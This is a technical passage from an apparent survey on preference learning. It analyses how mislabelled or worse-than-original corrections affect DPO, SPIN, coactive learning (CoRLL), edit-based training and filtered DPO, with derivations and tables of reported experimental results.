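To generalise this, let $\bar U$ be the policy's expected utility. Raising the log-weight of response $k$ by a small amount changes $\bar U$ at the rate $p_k(U_k - \bar U)$, because the extra probability comes from all the other responses in proportion to how probable they are. For a step of size $\eta$ on a pair with chosen response $c$ and rejected response $r$,

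$$\Delta \bar U \approx \eta\,\big[\,p_c(U_c - \bar U) - p_r(U_r - \bar U)\,\big]$$

This formula depends on how each response compares with the policy's average and how probable the response is. It doesn't include the label or the utility gap between the two responses.

| Chosen | Rejected | Label | Value of the bracket | Expected utility after a step of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | correct | +0.165 | 0.90 |
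| A | B | correct | +0.141 | 0.89 |
| B | C | correct | +0.024 | 0.83 |
| C | B | wrong | −0.024 | 0.80 |
| B | A | wrong | −0.141 | 0.76 |
| C | A | wrong | −0.165 | 0.73 |

The pair "B over C" is unusual. Its label is correct and a very small step helps, but the gain is gone by the time the log-weights have moved by 0.5. At that point the policy gives B a probability of 0.43 and C only 0.05. Any further training on this pair lowers expected utility, because B is below average and making it more probable does more harm than suppressing the rare C can offset.

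A wrong-direction pair does less harm when both responses are above the policy's average. If the policy's summaries average 6, the bracket for the pair "7 over 8" is $p_c \times 1 - p_r \times 2$. The gain from promoting the 7 offsets part of the loss from demoting the 8, and if the 7 is more than twice as probable as the 8, the pair raises expected utility despite its wrong label. If the average is 7.5, both terms are negative, so the pair always lowers expected utility.

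If the policy would almost never write the alternative, as is common with human text, then $p_c \approx 0$ and the first term is negligible. Nearly all of the immediate damage then comes from lowering the probability of a good draft.

This tabular calculation covers a single prompt, so it ignores generalisation across prompts, which is the purpose of training a network. It also gives each response its own weight, while in a language model all responses share parameters. Because any particular text has a tiny probability, A, B and C are best read as groups of similar responses.

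### Why this is not random label noise

Random label flipping reverses each pair with the same probability $\varepsilon$, regardless of the prompt. Early in training, when all the weights are close to one half, a flipped pair cancels one correct pair, so the average update keeps its direction but is multiplied by $1 - 2\varepsilon$. With 22% of labels flipped, every prompt still gets 56% of the correct update on average, so training is slower.

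Assigned labels go wrong on the prompts that the model already handles well, because its current response there is hard to beat. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong on the four-fifths of prompts that the model handles poorly, and 90% are wrong on the fifth that it handles well. The overall error rate is again 22%, but the multiplier is now +0.9 on the first group and −0.8 on the second. The model would keep improving on the first group while getting worse on the second, and an average score over all prompts could easily hide the decline. A loss that corrects for a single flip rate across the dataset won't fix this.

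Judges' errors also cluster, but mostly on close pairs, where they do little harm. If the two responses are equally probable, the formula reduces to $\eta\, p\,(U_c - U_r)$, which is small when $U_c$ and $U_r$ are close. Errors in assigned labels aren't limited to close pairs, so they can do more harm.

DPO pushes down the probability of even a good response if the pipeline always marks it as rejected. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that, when labels follow true preferences, a DPO step makes a response more probable if it beats its rivals more often than the policy's implicit reward predicts, and less probable if it beats them less often. A response that is always marked as rejected has a recorded win rate of zero. The predicted win rate is always higher than that, so by the same reasoning the push is always downward.

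### The ceiling set by the chosen responses

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which always labels the dataset's answer as chosen and the policy's own as rejected, shows where this leads over many rounds. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* proves that if each round reaches its optimum, and the model can represent that optimum, the next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

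where $\lambda$ plays the part of DPO's $\beta$. Responses that are more common in the data than in the policy's output gain probability, and the others lose it. Utility appears nowhere in the equation. The process stops when the policy's distribution equals the data's, and this is where the ceiling comes from.

Suppose the people who wrote the dataset produce A, B and C with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, for an expected utility of 0.69. The policy from the table starts at 0.83. One round of SPIN lowers it to 0.69 with $\lambda = 1$ and to 0.76 with $\lambda = 2$. The same rule would improve a policy that starts below 0.69.

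At the fixed point, the wrong labels do no harm because the pairs that push A up and the pairs that push it down cancel out on average, but above the fixed point these errors no longer cancel.

The SPIN experiments tested only a policy that started below the ceiling set by its data. The model was a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, and its average score over six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 in four rounds. It gained 2.66 points in the first round, 1.32 in the second and about one more in the last two together. The shrinking gains fit the theory, though a plateau could have other causes. The "human" answers came from UltraChat, a set of dialogues that OpenAI's Turbo models had generated, so the ceiling was the quality of an older chatbot.

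For ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset, Pan and colleagues derive a similar result. If the chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones independently from $\pi_l$, the optimal policy is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

When $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, the optimal policy is $\pi_w$, and the model ends up as good as its chosen responses. Pan and colleagues note that common values of $\beta$ lie between 0.03 and 0.1, which make the optimum far more extreme. In the three-response example with $\beta = 0.1$, the ratios 0.5, 1.67 and 2 are raised to the tenth power. The optimal policy almost never gives A, gives B a third of the time and C two-thirds of the time, and its expected utility is 0.36. C is the worst response and makes up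 only a fifth of the human data, but it is twice as common there as in the reference policy's output, and the method amplifies that difference. Real runs stop long before this optimum, so 0.36 does not predict their utility, but a policy trained on assigned labels can still end up much worse than the source it is supposed to imitate.

Pan and colleagues show that when the pipeline keeps drawing fresh rejected responses from the current policy and $\beta$ is small, the DPO gradient is close to that of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, plus a mild penalty for leaving the reference policy. This is because the gradients from pushing down the policy's own random samples with equal weight cancel out on average. They tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with high-quality chosen responses. On AlpacaEval 2, which scores a model by its win rate against a fixed opponent, online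 DPO raised the score from 12.7 to 37.6, and supervised fine-tuning raised it to 35.8. On a second dataset, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7.

In this setting, a wrong-direction pair in effect trains the model to imitate the worse response. This assumes that the rejected responses are random samples from the policy, so that the downward pushes on them cancel out on average. If the pipeline instead rejects a draft that it had earlier picked as the best of several, training mostly lowers the probability of the policy's best responses.

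Pan and colleagues' other experiments also support the importance of the chosen response. They used a reward model to sort the responses to each prompt into five quality tiers. When the rejected response was always the worst one, improving the chosen response from "low" to "best" on UltraFeedback raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen response was always the best one, changing the rejected response moved the score only between 33.6 and 36.5. In a separate comparison with identical chosen responses, widening the quality gap added just 0.8 to 1.4 points.

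All of these pairs were in the correct order according to the reward model, so the experiments provide little direct evidence about reversed labels (Geng and colleagues did train on reversed pairs). But they may show correct labels doing harm. On the smaller dataset, training on "low over worst" pairs cut the model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 74.3 to 66.5. Training with the best chosen responses also lowered the score, to 72.3, so some of the drop has another cause.

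### When both responses become less likely

The chosen response always gains probability in the tabular example, but in real language models it often loses some. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the margin, which grows as long as the rejected response falls faster than the chosen one. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) recorded this for GPT-2 Medium, a small model, on 100 preference pairs. Between the first pass through the data and the thousandth, the average log-probability fell from about −247 to −308 for the chosen responses and from about −259 to −437 for the rejected ones, so the gap grew from about 12 to 129.

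This run did very well on the training objective, yet the model became steadily less likely to write the responses it was supposed to prefer. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this effect *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that it also appears on test data.

*On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, adding a comparison with a very small weight cannot reduce the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. It does not guarantee that the chosen response's own score rises or that the rejected response's falls. In the paper's experiments with six Llama models, the chosen response's score sometimes fell after a training step, and the rejected response's sometimes rose. A wrong-direction pair will therefore make the 7-point summary more likely relative to the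 8-point draft, but both may become less likely overall. The probability then goes to summaries that nobody has compared with either.

The damage a wrong-direction pair does depends on where the lost probability goes. Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". The two negative answers have similar internal representations, so lowering one also lowers the other, and the rest of the update points in a direction unrelated to their shared meaning.

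Pan and colleagues state a theorem that a response absent from the preference data keeps exactly the same probability. This doesn't hold for a softmax policy even in the tabular example, where training only on A and B raised C's probability from 0.100 to 0.104. Razin and colleagues show that such changes can be very large.

Their main experiment is especially relevant to prompts the model already answers well. They sampled two answers to each unsafe request from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. On more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and a reward model picked the winner. DPO training on these pairs reduced Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Breaking the ties at random gave similar results, so the direction of the label hardly mattered for those pairs. The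 tabular formula would have predicted little change from swapping one good refusal for another, because it can't represent the two refusals lowering each other's probability.

Razin and colleagues predicted which pairs would lower the probability of the chosen response from the model's hidden embeddings, the internal vectors it computes at each position in a text. Their score sums these vectors over each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen response's sum. Pairs with high scores lowered the chosen response's probability, and pairs with low scores raised it. Training only on the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest scores (after correcting for response length) increased refusals.

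Edit distance, which counts the changes between two texts, did not predict displacement in the same tests, so user edits may not cause especially severe displacement even though they share most of their words with the draft.

The chosen response's likelihood doesn't always fall, though some explanations make the fall sound unavoidable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises one such argument. Averaged over responses drawn from the reference policy, the log-ratio between the trained and the reference policy equals minus a KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is never negative. The average log-likelihood of such responses can therefore only fall. This argument applies when the chosen responses resemble samples from the reference policy, but it doesn't cover chosen text from elsewhere. In Razin and colleagues'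 data, the chosen responses in some pairs gained probability.

### What each half of the pair contributes

The rejected response affects the loss more than the chosen one does. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that pushing the rejected response's probability toward zero drives the loss to its minimum, whatever happens to the chosen response. For example, with $\beta = 0.1$, if the chosen response's probability drops from its starting value of 0.4 to 0.2 while the rejected response's drops from 0.1 to 0.001, the loss still falls from 0.69 to 0.52. The gradient with respect to the rejected response's probability contains the factor $1/\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, so the loss becomes more sensitive to that probability as it shrinks.

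Lowering the probability of a response that is already rare has a side effect known as squeezing. Suppose a model gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a gradient step lowers only the log-probability of the third. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03. The second response also loses probability, although it wasn't labelled, and the first gains what the other two lose. In the tabular version of DPO, the chosen response's gradient cancels this effect, but in real text the two responses stop sharing a context at the first word where they differ, and the cancellation stops there. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that on-policy rejected responses cause less squeezing because the model already gives them high probability. When the rejected response is the model's current one, squeezing is therefore probably a minor problem,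 and the larger one is that the model loses a response it would have used.

The chosen response seems to matter more for what the finished model writes. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) split the DPO gradient into a chosen half and a rejected half, and checked at many points during training whether each was moving the model toward the answers the final model would give. On new prompts from the same source as the training data, nearly all of this movement came from the chosen half, and the rejected half had no clear effect. On related prompts from a different dataset, the chosen half contributed more at first and the rejected half contributed more later. Removing the rejected half early in training, or the chosen half late, lowered the model's win rate, so each half was useful even while it opposed the other.

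These tests used two small models and measured movement toward the final answers, regardless of their quality. The updates for the chosen and rejected responses also interfere with each other. In some runs where *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakened the update that lowers the rejected response's probability, that response became more probable, because the update for the chosen response raised the probability of both.

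If the pattern holds for wrong labels, training on "7 over 8" would first make the model's news summaries more like the 7-point one. The push away from the 8-point draft would appear later and on other kinds of prompts, so a developer who checked only news summaries would miss it.

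## Learning from user corrections that may be worse than the original

When a user corrects a draft, the learner gets two texts, with no score for either and no guarantee that the second is better. Coactive learning is a theory of what can be learned from such pairs. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) introduced it for search engines, film recommendation and machine translation. In round $t$, the learner receives a context $x_t$ and presents its best guess $y_t$. The user returns a correction $\bar y_t$, which doesn't have to be the best possible response $y_t^*$, and the learner updates as if $\bar y_t$ were better than $y_t$.

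The theory judges the learner by its average regret, the average distance between what it presented and the best it could have presented:

$$\text{REG}_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u(x_t,y_t^*) - u(x_t,y_t)\big]$$

In *Coactive Learning* (2015), a longer version of the theory, Shivaswamy and Joachims model the user as picking the best response from the limited set the user considers. If that set includes the current response, the correction can't be worse. Wrong-direction pairs, in which the correction is worse than the original, therefore come from users who don't compare the two or who misjudge which is better.

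### Measuring how bad a correction is

Feedback is *strictly α-informative* if every correction closes at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the distance to the best response, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1:

$$u(x_t,\bar y_t) - u(x_t,y_t) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big[u(x_t,y_t^*) - u(x_t,y_t)\big]$$

Real users will break this condition, so Shivaswamy and Joachims subtract a *slack* $\xi_t$ from the right-hand side, large enough for the correction to satisfy it. If $\alpha = 0.5$ and the current response is 0.3 below the best one, the correction has to gain at least 0.15 without slack.

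| What the user returns | Change in utility | Slack needed |
|---|---|---|
| A good correction | +0.2 | 0 |
| A small improvement | +0.1 | 0.05 |
| The draft, unchanged | 0 | 0.15 |
| A worse text | −0.1 | 0.25 |

The 2012 paper doesn't allow negative slack, but the 2015 version does, so the good correction in the first row would have a slack of −0.05 and offset part of the slack from a bad one. If the current response is already the best possible, the distance is zero and the slack equals the utility lost in the edit.

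A weaker condition, *expected α-informative* feedback, requires the gain only on average over the user's possible corrections. For example, at the same distance of 0.3, a user might produce the best response 70% of the time and make the draft worse by 0.2 the other 30%. The average gain is $0.21 - 0.06 = 0.15$, so the expected slack is zero. As the learner improves, the same mix of good and bad corrections starts to require slack. At a distance of 0.05, the good corrections can gain only 0.05 each, so the average change is −0.025 and the expected slack is 0.05.

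### The regret bound

Shivaswamy and Joachims prove their main result for a simple learner called the preference perceptron. They assume that utility is a weighted sum of known features, $u(x,y) = w_* \cdot \phi(x,y)$, where the learner doesn't know the weights $w_*$ and no feature vector is longer than $R$. The learner starts with weights of zero, presents the response that scores highest under its current weights $w_t$, and then updates:

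$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \phi(x_t,\bar y_t) - \phi(x_t,y_t)$$

The proof begins with the length of the weight vector. Squaring the update gives

$$\lVert w_{t+1}\rVert^2 = \lVert w_t\rVert^2 + 2\,w_t\cdot\big[\phi(x_t,\bar y_t) - \phi(x_t,y_t)\big] + \lVert \phi(x_t,\bar y_t) - \phi(x_t,y_t)\rVert^2$$

The middle term is never positive, because $y_t$ had the highest score under $w_t$. The last term is at most $4R^2$. After $T$ rounds, the weight vector therefore has length at most $2R\sqrt{T}$.

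Next, take the product of the update with the true weights $w_*$. Each round adds exactly the utility that the correction gained, so $w_{T+1}\cdot w_*$ is the total gain. A product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), which gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u(x_t,\bar y_t) - u(x_t,y_t)\big] \;\le\; 2R\,\lVert w_*\rVert\sqrt{T}$$

The results so far hold whether or not the corrections improve the response. Since the total gain grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, the average gain per round can't stay above any fixed positive value as $T$ grows. If every correction closes a fixed share of the distance to the best response, the average distance must shrink too. But if some corrections make the response worse, their losses can cancel the gains from the others while the distance stays large.

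Substituting the definition of slack and dividing by $\alpha T$ finishes the proof:

$$\text{REG}_T \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t \;+\; \frac{2R\,\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

With $R = \lVert w_*\rVert = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the second term is 0.04 after 10,000 rounds and keeps shrinking. The first term shrinks only if the average slack does. If one correction in ten has a slack of 0.25 and the others have none, the first term stays at 0.05 however long the learner trains.

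This upper bound is sometimes exact. Suppose the user always returns the draft unchanged at a distance of 0.3. The learner never updates, so its regret stays at 0.3, which equals the slack term ($0.15/0.5$). The text that was worse by 0.1 contributes $0.25/0.5 = 0.5$, of which 0.3 is the regret from learning nothing and 0.2 allows for learning something false.

Shivaswamy and Joachims also show that no coactive learner can improve on the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate in general, even if the user always returns the best response. In their worst case, each context has its own feature, so a correction in one round gives the learner no information about the next. Updating once every $k$ rounds multiplies the second term by $\sqrt{k}$ and does not change the slack term.

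### Clicks as corrections

Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether real behaviour fits the assumption by reusing data from 16 undergraduates who had answered ten questions with Google. They built a "corrected" ranking by moving every result that a student had clicked to the top, and five people judged how relevant the results were. The corrected ranking was better for about 60% of queries, worse for about 10% and equal for about 30%. In 88% of the ties, the clicks had not changed the ranking, so a learner could easily detect and drop these pairs. Among the remaining pairs, the corrected ranking was worse in roughly one in seven.

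Some students saw deliberately damaged rankings, with the top ten results reversed or the top two swapped, and their clicks were accurate too. But the rankings were all of normal quality or worse, so the study gives little idea of how accurate clicks would be on a ranking already close to the best possible.

The same paper tested the learner on a Yahoo ranking dataset, with simulated users who moved the five most relevant pages to the top. When the users judged relevance by a linear utility function that the learner could represent, regret fell toward zero. When they used the dataset's own relevance labels, which no linear function fits perfectly, regret settled above zero, as the bound allows. In a film recommendation test, a simulated user who had already received a top-rated film gave the same film as feedback, so the learner made no update when no other film could be better.

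*Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation* (2013) reports that earlier coactive learning algorithms can be unstable and ineffective when user feedback is very noisy and biased. It proposes an algorithm that shows users a slightly perturbed version of the learner's best-guess ranking. It proves regret bounds for this algorithm and reports that it substantially outperformed earlier methods, including in a study on a live search engine.

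A perturbation could help, for example, when users tend to click the second result whatever it is. With a fixed ranking, each of these clicks promotes the same page, and the learner treats the habit as a preference. If the system randomly swaps the first two results before showing them, each page gets about half of these clicks, and the errors largely cancel. However, users sometimes see a slightly worse ranking than the system could have given them.

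### CoRLL: corrections for language models

*Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley et al., 2024) introduces CoRLL, an algorithm that applies the idea to language models. The policy answers a prompt, the user returns a correction, and CoRLL takes a DPO step on a batch of these pairs, with the correction as chosen and the policy's response as rejected. CoRLL can also sample several responses and show the user the one with the highest implicit reward, although the two large experiments used only one sample per prompt.

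Tucker and colleagues extend the regret bound to any learner that trains on pairs. The slack term stays the same, and the learner's cumulative loss replaces $2R\lVert w_*\rVert\sqrt{T}$. If the learner always presents its top-scoring response, that loss is the total gain of the corrections, so the new theorem nearly restates the definition of slack. Low regret still requires the total gain to grow more slowly than the number of rounds. The perceptron proof establishes this slower growth for linear utility, but Tucker and colleagues don't expect a similar formula for deep networks.

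Real users would have cost too much, so Tucker and colleagues used another language model to simulate them. For each task, they trained this "expert" with DPO on an existing preference dataset and treated its implicit reward as the true utility. The two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as the policy, and answering as a helpful assistant, with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

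The expert gave feedback in two ways. In the main one, it wrote five responses to the prompt and returned the one that beat the policy's response by the smallest amount. In the other, it rewrote only the last 5 to 20 tokens (word fragments) of the policy's response. The policy's reward rose with both, even when the expert rewrote just the last five tokens of a summary.

Sometimes none of the expert's five responses beat the policy's. Tucker and colleagues handled this in two ways:

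- In the clean runs, the user "could not improve" the response, and the model made no update.
- In the noisy runs, the user returned the best of the five losing responses, and CoRLL trained on it as the preferred one.

The noisy runs therefore contain the same mistake as recording the 7-point summary as preferred over the 8-point draft. As the policy improved, the share of pairs that marked the worse response as preferred rose above 35% on summarization and 45% on the assistant task. GPT-4 then compared responses from the trained models with those from the starting model, judging which was better and which was more similar to the expert's.

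| Task | Training pairs | Win rate over starting model | More similar to expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Corrections, clean | 0.6735 | 0.8530 |
| Summarization | Corrections, noisy | 0.6730 | 0.8340 |
| Summarization | Two policy samples, correctly labelled | 0.5595 | 0.7505 |
| Assistant | Corrections, clean | 0.5875 | 0.9240 |
| Assistant | Corrections, noisy | 0.5894 | 0.8745 |
| Assistant | Two policy samples, correctly labelled | 0.5440 | 0.8280 |

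The wrong-direction pairs made almost no difference to the win rates, but they made the models less similar to the expert, by about two points on summarization and five on the assistant task. Even so, the noisy corrections gave better results than perfectly labelled pairs of the policy's own samples. CoRLL also learned from noisy summaries when Tucker and colleagues replaced DPO with a related loss, IPO, though it did slightly worse.

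A third experiment deliberately added errors. A small GPT-2 model continued film reviews, and the expert rewarded continuations that were both positive and fluent. An earlier expert that rewarded only positivity had learned to append the same text to every review. This time the expert wrote 100 candidates per prompt. With a set probability of up to 0.4, the simulated user returned the best candidate that was worse than the policy's response. If none was worse, it returned the worst candidate, and the resulting pair was still correct. Reward on held-out prompts improved at every noise level, even after the share of pairs that preferred the worse response had settled at around 40%.

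### How much robustness these experiments show

Tucker and colleagues conclude that CoRLL is robust to label noise and therefore promising when feedback quality is hard to control. Their experiments support a narrower claim, because the wrong-direction pairs were about as mild as such pairs can be.

The simulated user normally returned the best losing candidate. Suppose the quality of the expert's responses follows a normal distribution, and the policy's response is better than 90% of them. If five independent candidates all lose, a random one of them falls short by 1.48 standard deviations on average, but the best of them by only 0.56. In the film experiment, about 90 of the 100 candidates would lose, and the best of those would fall short by about 0.06 standard deviations, which is nearly a tie. A mislabelling rate of 40% is high, but the losses here were probably small, and the regret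 bound depends on their size as well as their number.

The candidates also came from a stronger model, so a losing response may still have been above the policy's average. In that case, the first-order formula for expected utility predicts less harm and sometimes a gain. The chosen response was always the expert's work (or, with edits, ended with the expert's work), so the policy learned to write like the expert even when the label was wrong. Corrections from a user who is worse than the model at the task would not provide this protection.

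The timing of the errors was also favourable. The expert could easily beat the untrained policy, so most early pairs were correct, and the high error rates came only after the policy had learned from them. In the film experiment, Tucker and colleagues had to train for three passes through the data instead of one before the policy was good enough to reach the intended noise rates. In a pipeline that starts with a strong model and weak corrections, most of the wrong-direction pairs would be present from the beginning.

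The equal win rates are also less precise than their four decimal places suggest. GPT-4 made 2,000 judgments per comparison, but on only 100 prompts, each judged 20 times. Repeating a judgment doesn't make up for a small sample of prompts, so a real difference of a few points could have gone undetected. The drop in similarity on the assistant task might be a sign of damage that doesn't show up in the win rate.

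Finally, simulated users don't have the habits of real ones. The simulated expert's errors were just the samples left over when none beat the model's response. Clinicians who edit AI-drafted notes, by contrast, can repeatedly add facts that the model never received. A harder test of CoRLL would have the expert return the worst of the five candidates, draw the candidates from a weaker model, or show one consistent bad habit.

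### A theory of users who sometimes make drafts worse

Slack measures the damage from bad corrections without assuming anything about why users make them. Misra and colleagues instead make assumptions about how users behave. One is the balance equation, under which an edit that improves a text is more likely than its reverse. Another is that, whatever the draft, the user produces the best response with probability at least $\gamma$.

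Under these two assumptions, Misra and colleagues prove that each round of edits moves the texts closer to the optimal policy $\pi_\star$, multiplying their distance from it by at most $1-\gamma$. They measure the distance between two distributions by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If $\gamma = 0.2$ and the drafts start at a distance of 0.5, the edited texts are at most 0.4 away. In effect, $\pi_\star$ is the mix of texts users would eventually produce if they edited the same documents over and over.

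Once the drafts follow $\pi_\star$, edits from any text A to any text B are exactly as common as edits from B to A, so half of all edits that change a text's quality make it worse. The other half offset these errors, and supervised training on the edited texts would not change the policy.

Misra and colleagues use this to design an online learner that trains only on the edited texts, in rounds of increasing length. Its total regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so its average regret approaches zero even though users sometimes make drafts worse. They measure regret against $\pi_\star$, while coactive learning measures it against the best response to each prompt, so the two bounds are not directly comparable, even though theirs looks much better.

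The difference can be large. In their example, a user who satisfies the assumptions ignores the draft. With ten possible responses and $\gamma = 0.2$, this user returns the best response 28% of the time and each of the others 8%, and so makes a perfect draft worse 72% of the time. The optimal policy has the same probabilities, so a model that gives the best response to only 28% of prompts has zero regret by this standard.

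The theory also measures quality by how little the user edits. That makes sense for a writing assistant that should match someone's taste, but for clinical notes it would reward a model for guessing a lab result that the doctor was going to add.

For training on a fixed log of edits, the theory predicts a trade-off between two methods. Supervised fine-tuning imitates the edited texts, so it can't get much closer to $\pi_\star$ than those texts are, no matter how many it trains on. It should work well when users make thorough edits (a large $\gamma$) and poorly when they fix only a little at a time. DPO uses the direction of each edit, so its guarantee doesn't depend on $\gamma$, but the guarantee does require that the balance equation holds and that the data covers the responses a trained policy might give.

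Misra and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B as the writing assistant and Qwen 3 32B as the user. The user had hidden style preferences, such as brevity or a question-and-answer format. A "strong" user edited for all of these preferences, while a "weak" user edited for a random few. At test time, a strong user edited 200 new responses from each trained model. The table shows the average amount of editing relative to response length, so lower is better.

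| Method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

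As predicted, supervised fine-tuning on summaries helped a great deal with the strong user's edits and hardly at all with the weak user's. DPO did better than supervised fine-tuning with the weak user's edits on both tasks. But with the strong user's edits to summaries, DPO made the model worse than no training did, and the result was the same when a different language model played the user at test time.

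Bad edits are probably not the main reason, since the strong user was trying to satisfy every preference. Misra and colleagues' DPO models tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, and the repetitions had to be trimmed before scoring. Adding the supervised loss reduced the editing on those summaries from 1.08 to 0.21, although some models trained on both losses also repeated text.

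The last method in the table keeps all the trained models and learns during use whose responses need the least editing. It was not the best on any of the four datasets, but it had the smallest worst-case gap to the best method (0.16, against 0.87 for DPO). This makes it useful when a developer doesn't know how good the users' edits are, because a model damaged by bad edits soon gets chosen less often. But it can detect the damage only if users edit the bad responses more, so it doesn't protect against users who consistently prefer a worse text.

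## Leaving the comparison out

The simplest way to handle a prompt on which no candidate beats the current response is to skip it. A judge scores the current response along with the candidates, and the pipeline stores a pair only if a candidate scores higher. In the news-summary example, the draft scores 8 and the best alternative scores 7, so the pipeline stores nothing.

This no-update rule needs a judge, or a user who can decline to edit. A pipeline that already scores five candidates only has to score one more response. With edits, users apply the rule themselves when they leave a good draft alone, as the simulated users did in CoRLL's clean runs. Users who change good drafts anyway are a problem, and a pipeline without a judge can only try to identify them. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates how attentive each user is and trains only on comparisons from the most attentive 80%. This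 raised the average reward by over 10% over using everyone's comparisons. However, the users were simulated from a model of user behaviour, so real users would probably be harder to sort.

### Filtered DPO

Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, apply a related rule to an existing set of preference pairs. Their algorithm, fDPO, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the policy on demonstrations.
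2. Train a reward model $r$ on the preference pairs.
3. At the start of each epoch (one pass through the data), have the policy write one new response $y$ to the prompt of every remaining pair.
4. If $r(x,y) > r(x,y_w)$, delete the pair for good.
5. Train the policy with DPO for one epoch on the pairs that are left, then return to step 3.

The filter doesn't use the rejected response, so it can delete a correctly labeled pair. For example, if the preferred summary in a pair scores 7 and the rejected one scores 3, the filter deletes the pair when the policy's own summary scores 8. This is intentional, because making the 7-point summary more probable could worsen a policy that usually writes better ones.

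For the same reason, fDPO can miss a wrong label. Suppose the policy's summaries average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and the 8-point draft was lucky. A new summary beats the 7 only 16% of the time, so the wrong-direction pair "7 over 8" has an 84% chance of passing the first filter, even with a perfect reward model. Scoring the two stored responses against each other would have caught the error.

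Morimura and colleagues tested fDPO on small models from the open Pythia family. They used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, both to build most of the data and to evaluate the results. For the AlpacaFarm instruction-following prompts, they made two kinds of pairs from the policy's own samples. High-quality pairs combined the best of 16 responses with a random one of the other 15, and low-quality pairs combined the better of two responses with the worse.

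A 1.4-billion-parameter policy trained with fDPO on an equal mixture of high-quality and low-quality pairs did about as well as one trained with ordinary DPO on high-quality pairs alone. The filter used a reward model with only 160 million parameters. For a 160-million-parameter policy trained only on low-quality pairs, fDPO improved on DPO by 4.10%, with a standard error of 1.87%.

They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, replacing either 75% or 50% of the original responses with the starting model's own. The win rates are against the starting model, with GPT-4o as the judge.

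| Task | Original responses | Gold score, DPO | Gold score, fDPO | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, fDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 25% | 1.42 | 1.94 | 54.3% | 62.8% |
| Helpful | 50% | 1.72 | 1.85 | 57.5% | 60.2% |
| Harmless | 25% | 2.66 | 3.20 | 89.1% | 94.4% |
| Harmless | 50% | 2.74 | 3.23 | 85.6% | 95.5% |

Filtering helped in all four settings. For helpfulness, the gain was much smaller when more of the data was already good. Two people compared fDPO's answers with DPO's on 50 prompts per task, and preferred fDPO's in 66% of judgments for helpfulness and 60% for harmlessness. With so few prompts, the 60% could easily be due to chance.

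These experiments provide little evidence about wrong labels. The same gold model labelled every AlpacaFarm pair and graded the trained policies, so none of those pairs was in the wrong order by the evaluation's standard. fDPO removed mostly correctly labelled pairs with mediocre chosen responses.

### Does a poor chosen response do more harm?

fDPO checks only the chosen response because Morimura and colleagues argue that a poor chosen response does more harm than a good rejected one. A language model has many good ways to answer, they reason, so suppressing one leaves the others available. Promoting a poor response, on the other hand, takes probability away from all the good ones, since probabilities sum to one.

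They support this with a calculation. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the policy's parameters, the probability of a response changes by

$$\Delta\pi(y \mid x) \approx \pi(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)\cdot\Delta\theta$$

Assume that the gradients of the two log-probabilities are about equally long and nearly perpendicular. A DPO step then raises one log-probability by about as much as it lowers the other, and the sizes of the changes in probability have the ratio

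$$\frac{|\Delta\pi(y_w \mid x)|}{|\Delta\pi(y_l \mid x)|} \approx \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}$$
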